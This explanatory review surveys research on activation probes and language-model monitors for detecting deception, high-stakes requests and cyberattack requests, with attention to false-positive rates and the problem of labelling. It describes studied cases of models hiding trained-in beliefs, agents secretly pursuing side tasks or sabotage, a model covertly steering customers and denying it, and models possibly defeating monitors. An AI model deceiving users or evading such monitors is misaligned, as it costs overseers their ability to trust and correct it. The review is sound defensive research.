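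Even a weak detector can be useful if its target is common. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best probe caught only 43 percent of high-stakes conversations at a false-positive rate of 1 percent. If 5 percent of conversations were high-stakes, 69 percent of the probe's alarms would be correct.

For half the alarms about deception to be correct, the false-positive rate in the first example would have to fall from 1 percent to just under 0.01 percent. To show that a detector is that good, the developer would need about 30,000 honest conversations without a single false alarm, because a detector that raises no false alarms on n honest conversations could still have a true rate as high as about 3/n. The problem is worse for agents, because a monitor may score every step of a task. A monitor with a false-positive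 rate of 1 percent per step and independent errors would flag about 40 percent of honest 50-step tasks at least once.

Results at a fixed false-positive rate also depend on setting the threshold correctly. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their deception probe caught at least 96 percent of deceptive answers at a false-positive rate of 1 percent. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the work, found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold, and got 73.2 percent after correcting it.

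### Why deception is hard to label

Labels for topic and syntax are easy to check by rereading the text. Some ordinary datasets contain many wrong labels, but annotators can correct them the same way. Rereading is often not enough to check a label for deception. Smith and colleagues argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, and that this is the main obstacle to progress on detecting it.

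Whether a statement is deceptive depends on the model's beliefs and aims. Biologists who study deception in animals can usually assume familiar drives, such as hunger and fear, and infer an animal's beliefs from what it does. Nobody knows which drives, if any, a language model has. In a plain chat, the model's only actions are its statements, so there is no other behavior to compare them with.

It can be hard to tell whether a misleading act was strategic. A dog may learn that whining at the door gets it into the garden, and so mislead its owner without any idea of what the owner believes. Smith and colleagues see the same ambiguity in a model that learned to assess loan applications from data biased against some nationalities. During training, a monitor penalised any mention of nationality, and the model came to describe applicants from the disfavoured groups in more critical language. The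 model may have planned to hide the bias, or just learned to use that wording.

A model's false answer may also be role-play rather than an attempt to deceive. In one prompt from the honesty benchmark MASK, the model is a secret service agent who has to hide a possible security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro told the President that everything was secure, but it also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. MASK counts this answer as dishonest. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who had probably written such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. The question itself may have made the model suspicious, so these guesses are weak evidence of how it understood the scene while playing it. Role-play could also explain deception in the widely used insider-trading test, because the manager whom the model deceives is a character in a story.

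A prompt can also change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. After the MASK prompts, by contrast, Gemini almost always gave its real identity when told to stop role-playing. In the first case, "I am Qwen" may therefore be a sincere mistake, although it looks like a clear example of a lie.

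### Workarounds and newer datasets

Smith and colleagues consider five ways around the problem and find all of them useful but insufficient:

- Detecting statements that the model knows to be false, whatever its intent, still requires researchers to establish what the model believes.
- Labelling transcripts by the model's written reasoning treats every unspoken deception as honest. It also can't distinguish a deception detector from a detector of talk about deception.
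- Fine-tuning a model to hold a secret belief may change only what it says. If the training also teaches the model to hide the belief well, researchers can no longer check for it by asking.
- Studying agents at work gives better evidence of belief, because their actions can contradict their words. But there are more possible explanations for what an agent does, and current models may not deceive strategically in natural settings at all.
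- Detectors trained on simple lies may generalise to strategic ones. Without labelled examples of the strategic kind, nobody can test whether they do.

Later work has made progress on the first three. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) assembled 163,016 transcripts. Most contain a statement that contradicts something earlier in the transcript, such as a tool's output. In many, the assistant first answers a question honestly or deceptively, then says "Yes" or "No" when asked whether the answer was accurate. All four combinations occur, so neither the first answer nor the final word is enough on its own to determine the label.

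They estimate that 0.74 percent of their labels are wrong. This is low for a deception dataset, but too high for measuring very small false-positive rates. If the errors fall evenly on both classes, a flawless detector would seem to raise 74 false alarms per 10,000 honest transcripts. A useful monitor for rare deception can raise only about one. Their definition also leaves out intent and misleading statements that are true. *AgentDecept* (2026) covers some of what they omit. It labels an agent's reports by comparing them with what the agent had observed, and has separate targets for falsification, concealment and equivocation.

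Cooney and colleagues fine-tuned 13 models to hide something and tried to verify each hidden belief by checking that it appeared in the model's written reasoning and affected other tasks. For example, one model denied knowing the user's gender but used feminine endings when it translated the user's sentences into French. These checks provide much better evidence of belief than a denial alone, but they restrict the dataset to lies that researchers can detect in at least one way. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge this circularity.

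The two groups' results seem to conflict. Cooney and colleagues' detectors based on activations or word probabilities had a median balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on lies and on honest answers) of 0.81 to 0.85 on prompted lies, but only 0.50 to 0.65 on the 13 trained models. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested seven such models and one of their own, and reached an AUROC above 0.90 on five of the eight. Part of the difference may come from the measures used. Balanced accuracy, unlike AUROC, depends on a threshold, so a detector can rank lies above honest answers and still classify them badly in a new setting. A simple baseline, the model's own relative probability of admitting or denying that it had lied, had a median of 0.913, about the same as the 0.908 for the best-known of Hollinsworth and colleagues' new probes. This makes it doubtful that the new probe architecture explains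 the improvement.

### Probes built for use

The probes closest to everyday use mostly detect what users ask for or what a conversation is about. For example, McKenzie and colleagues trained a probe on Llama-3.3-70B to distinguish high-stakes from low-stakes requests, using examples written by GPT-4o. Its mean AUROC was above 0.91 on six outside datasets, including medical notes and tool use. This was comparable to medium-sized language models used as monitors, and the probe needed about a millionth of the computation. At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, the best language model caught 55 percent of high-stakes cases and the probe caught 43 percent.

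Labels for "high-stakes" are easier to check than labels for deception, even though the concept is vague. People agreed well with GPT-4o's labels, sometimes better than with one another. McKenzie and colleagues removed ambiguous cases from their test sets, so real traffic would probably be harder to classify. In one handwritten test, the probe flagged a question about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit, but not the same question without the word "emergency".

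In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their work informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini. They trained most of their probes on short prompts and tested them on long ones too, typically with an attack request among more than 900,000 tokens of ordinary code. The table shows the percentage of attacks the probes missed and the percentage of ordinary long prompts they wrongly flagged.

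| Probe | Short attacks missed | Attacks in long prompts missed | Ordinary long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged over all tokens | 13.7 | 99.1 | 0.5 |
| Attention (learns how to weight tokens) | 10.0 | 87.9 | 0.0 |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Highest-scoring window of ten tokens | 8.6 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Attention, scored by its highest tokens | 8.4 | 0.0 | 44.0 |

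The linear probe fails because averaging dilutes the signal. If 200 tokens of an attack each score 10 and 900,000 tokens of code each score −1, the average is still about −1. Taking the highest score avoids this, but gives a long harmless prompt many more chances to trigger an alarm. Averaging within short windows, a compromise between the two, did almost as well as training on long prompts, which cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

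Kramár and colleagues ran the long-prompt test only for cyberattacks, but dilution would affect probes for ordinary concepts too. For example, a probe for French that averaged over all tokens would miss one French sentence in a huge code file.

They accounted for base rates by weighting false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks when they set their thresholds. They also used a cascade, in which the probe classifies the clear cases and sends the uncertain ones to a language model. Sending 8 percent of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either monitor alone, though the error bars were wide.

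Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a similar system for blocking harmful content. A linear probe screens every exchange, and a stronger combination of probe and classifier checks the ones it flags. The first stage can therefore raise many false alarms without refusing any requests. Over a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the system refused 0.05 percent of harmless queries. Anthropic estimates that it adds about 1 percent to the computation required. If a deception monitor had the same false-positive rate and caught 95 percent of cases, but only 1 exchange in 10,000 was deceptive, 16 percent of the exchanges it flagged would be deceptive.

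### Monitoring what an agent does

Hollinsworth and colleagues come closer to monitoring a model's own deception. They gave agents ordinary computing tasks and told some agents to also pursue a hidden side task. After each action, they inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the replies "Yes" and "No". The best probes reached AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980 in two sets of environments. The strongest monitors that read only the text of the agents' actions reached 0.977 and 0.976.

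The probes had an advantage in this comparison because the agents' activations could carry traces of the instruction to pursue the side task, while the text monitors did not receive the system prompt. Earlier steps in the same episodes counted as negative examples, so a probe that detected only the instruction would have wrongly flagged them too. This limits the advantage but does not remove it, because the other negative examples came from agents with no such instruction.

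At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, the best probe on the largest Qwen model flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the side-task steps than an outside language model did. The researchers set each threshold on the test data, which a developer cannot do before deployment. They also warn that false positives may be a problem in realistic use. They did not monitor the same agents for an ordinary property, such as whether a step edits a file.

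### One general probe or several matched ones

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* found that matched probes did better than a universal one, and it advises organisations to define their threat models and choose probes to fit them. This makes sense for a developer with a specific worry, such as a model that deliberately underperforms on tests. But each additional probe adds false alarms. Sixteen probes with independent errors and a false-positive rate of 1 percent each would together flag about 15 percent of honest conversations. Keeping the total near 1 percent would require a rate of about 0.06 percent for each probe.

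Hollinsworth and colleagues' results weaken the case against a general probe. Their probes, trained on the whole collection, detected sabotage by agents and false statements by Chinese models about politically sensitive subjects. The universal probe in the earlier study was trained on only about 200 simple facts, so its poor results may reflect its training data more than any limit on general probes. The two studies used different models and mostly different tests. Running both kinds of probe on the same datasets would show how much matching still helps once the general probe has enough data.

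### Training data

Hollinsworth and colleagues found that their probes kept improving as they increased the training data from about 3,000 to 153,000 transcripts. This is better evidence that more data helps than that more varied data helps, because even the smallest training sets drew equally on all 28 families. To test variety, they would have to keep the number of transcripts fixed and change the number of families.

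*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives more direct evidence for fitting probes on varied contexts. Truth probes fitted only where the model complied with its instructions scored near zero on deceptive contexts at the final layer, while probes fitted on both kinds of context scored 1.000. The model therefore still represented the truth, and the first probes scored low because truth and compliance were confounded in the data used to fit them. One of the tested models had learned to answer falsely because training rewarded it.

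Real examples of deception will probably be scarce, but developers can collect plenty of honest ones. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested this situation on spam, an ordinary concept, and on dishonesty. With 1 to 10 positive examples, adding many negative ones raised AUROC by an average of 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty, compared with balanced training. With 50 to 150 positive examples, the gain nearly disappeared for both. The experiments used different models and numbers of negative examples, so the gains are not strictly comparable, but scarcity seems to affect the two concepts in much the same way.

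McKenzie and colleagues' probes also improved markedly with 32 labelled samples from each deployment setting. A company could easily label 32 medical conversations by how high the stakes are, but finding 32 confirmed cases of a model deceiving its users would be much harder.

### Checks across roles

Many lie detectors are less reliable under persona prompts, so role-play could also cause many false alarms. If 2 percent of a million conversations involve fiction or role-play and a probe flags half of those, that is 10,000 false alarms, about as many as in the original example. von Klinski and colleagues would count some of these alarms as correct, because they define a lie by the default assistant's beliefs. So before measuring how often a monitor is wrong, a developer has to decide whether it should flag the claims of a flat-earther character.

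A probe can also miss a problem because of the role the model is playing. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud provider and deny doing so, but to behave normally with free users. Their probe caught 94 percent of the false denials to business customers, with a false-positive rate of 2 percent, but flagged only 2 percent of the same denials to free users. The researchers suggest that the model, in its role for free users, may not believe it has the goal of steering customers. If so, the probe was right not to flag those denials, but an audit that tested only the free version would have missed the goal.

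### Combining probes with other signals

A second check can greatly improve precision if it makes different mistakes from the first. In the original example, suppose a second detector has the same error rates, makes independent errors, and examines every flagged conversation. About 90 correct alarms and 100 false ones would remain, raising precision from 0.9 percent to 47 percent. Real detectors share some errors, but McKenzie and colleagues found that averaging a probe's scores with those of a language model often worked better than either alone, even when the language model was the weaker of the two.

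For misuse, the second check can be a better reader, because the evidence is in the conversation. This works less well for deception, where the second check has to add information that the text lacks, such as a log of what an agent did. Sparse features labelled "deception" are a poor choice because many stayed inactive while a model lied. Written reasoning can help. Cooney and colleagues' best detector used it and reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, though partly because they had used the same reasoning to verify the models' beliefs.

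Pressure from training or attacks may also lead a model to defeat a monitor, and monitors for ordinary concepts seldom face this pressure. McKenzie and colleagues recommend using probes as one of several layers of defence because probes are sensitive to attack.

How good a deception probe must be depends on how the developer wants to use its score. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope, that lie detectors will be useful as one auditing tool among several, from a strong hope, that they will support high-confidence claims about a model's beliefs. One such claim would be that, with at least 95 percent probability, a model does not believe it has a particular goal. They consider the weak hope plausible but think the methods they tested fall well short of the strong one. A probe that raised the share of suspicious conversations among those an auditor reads from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100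 would save a lot of work, but it would not justify declaring a model honest.
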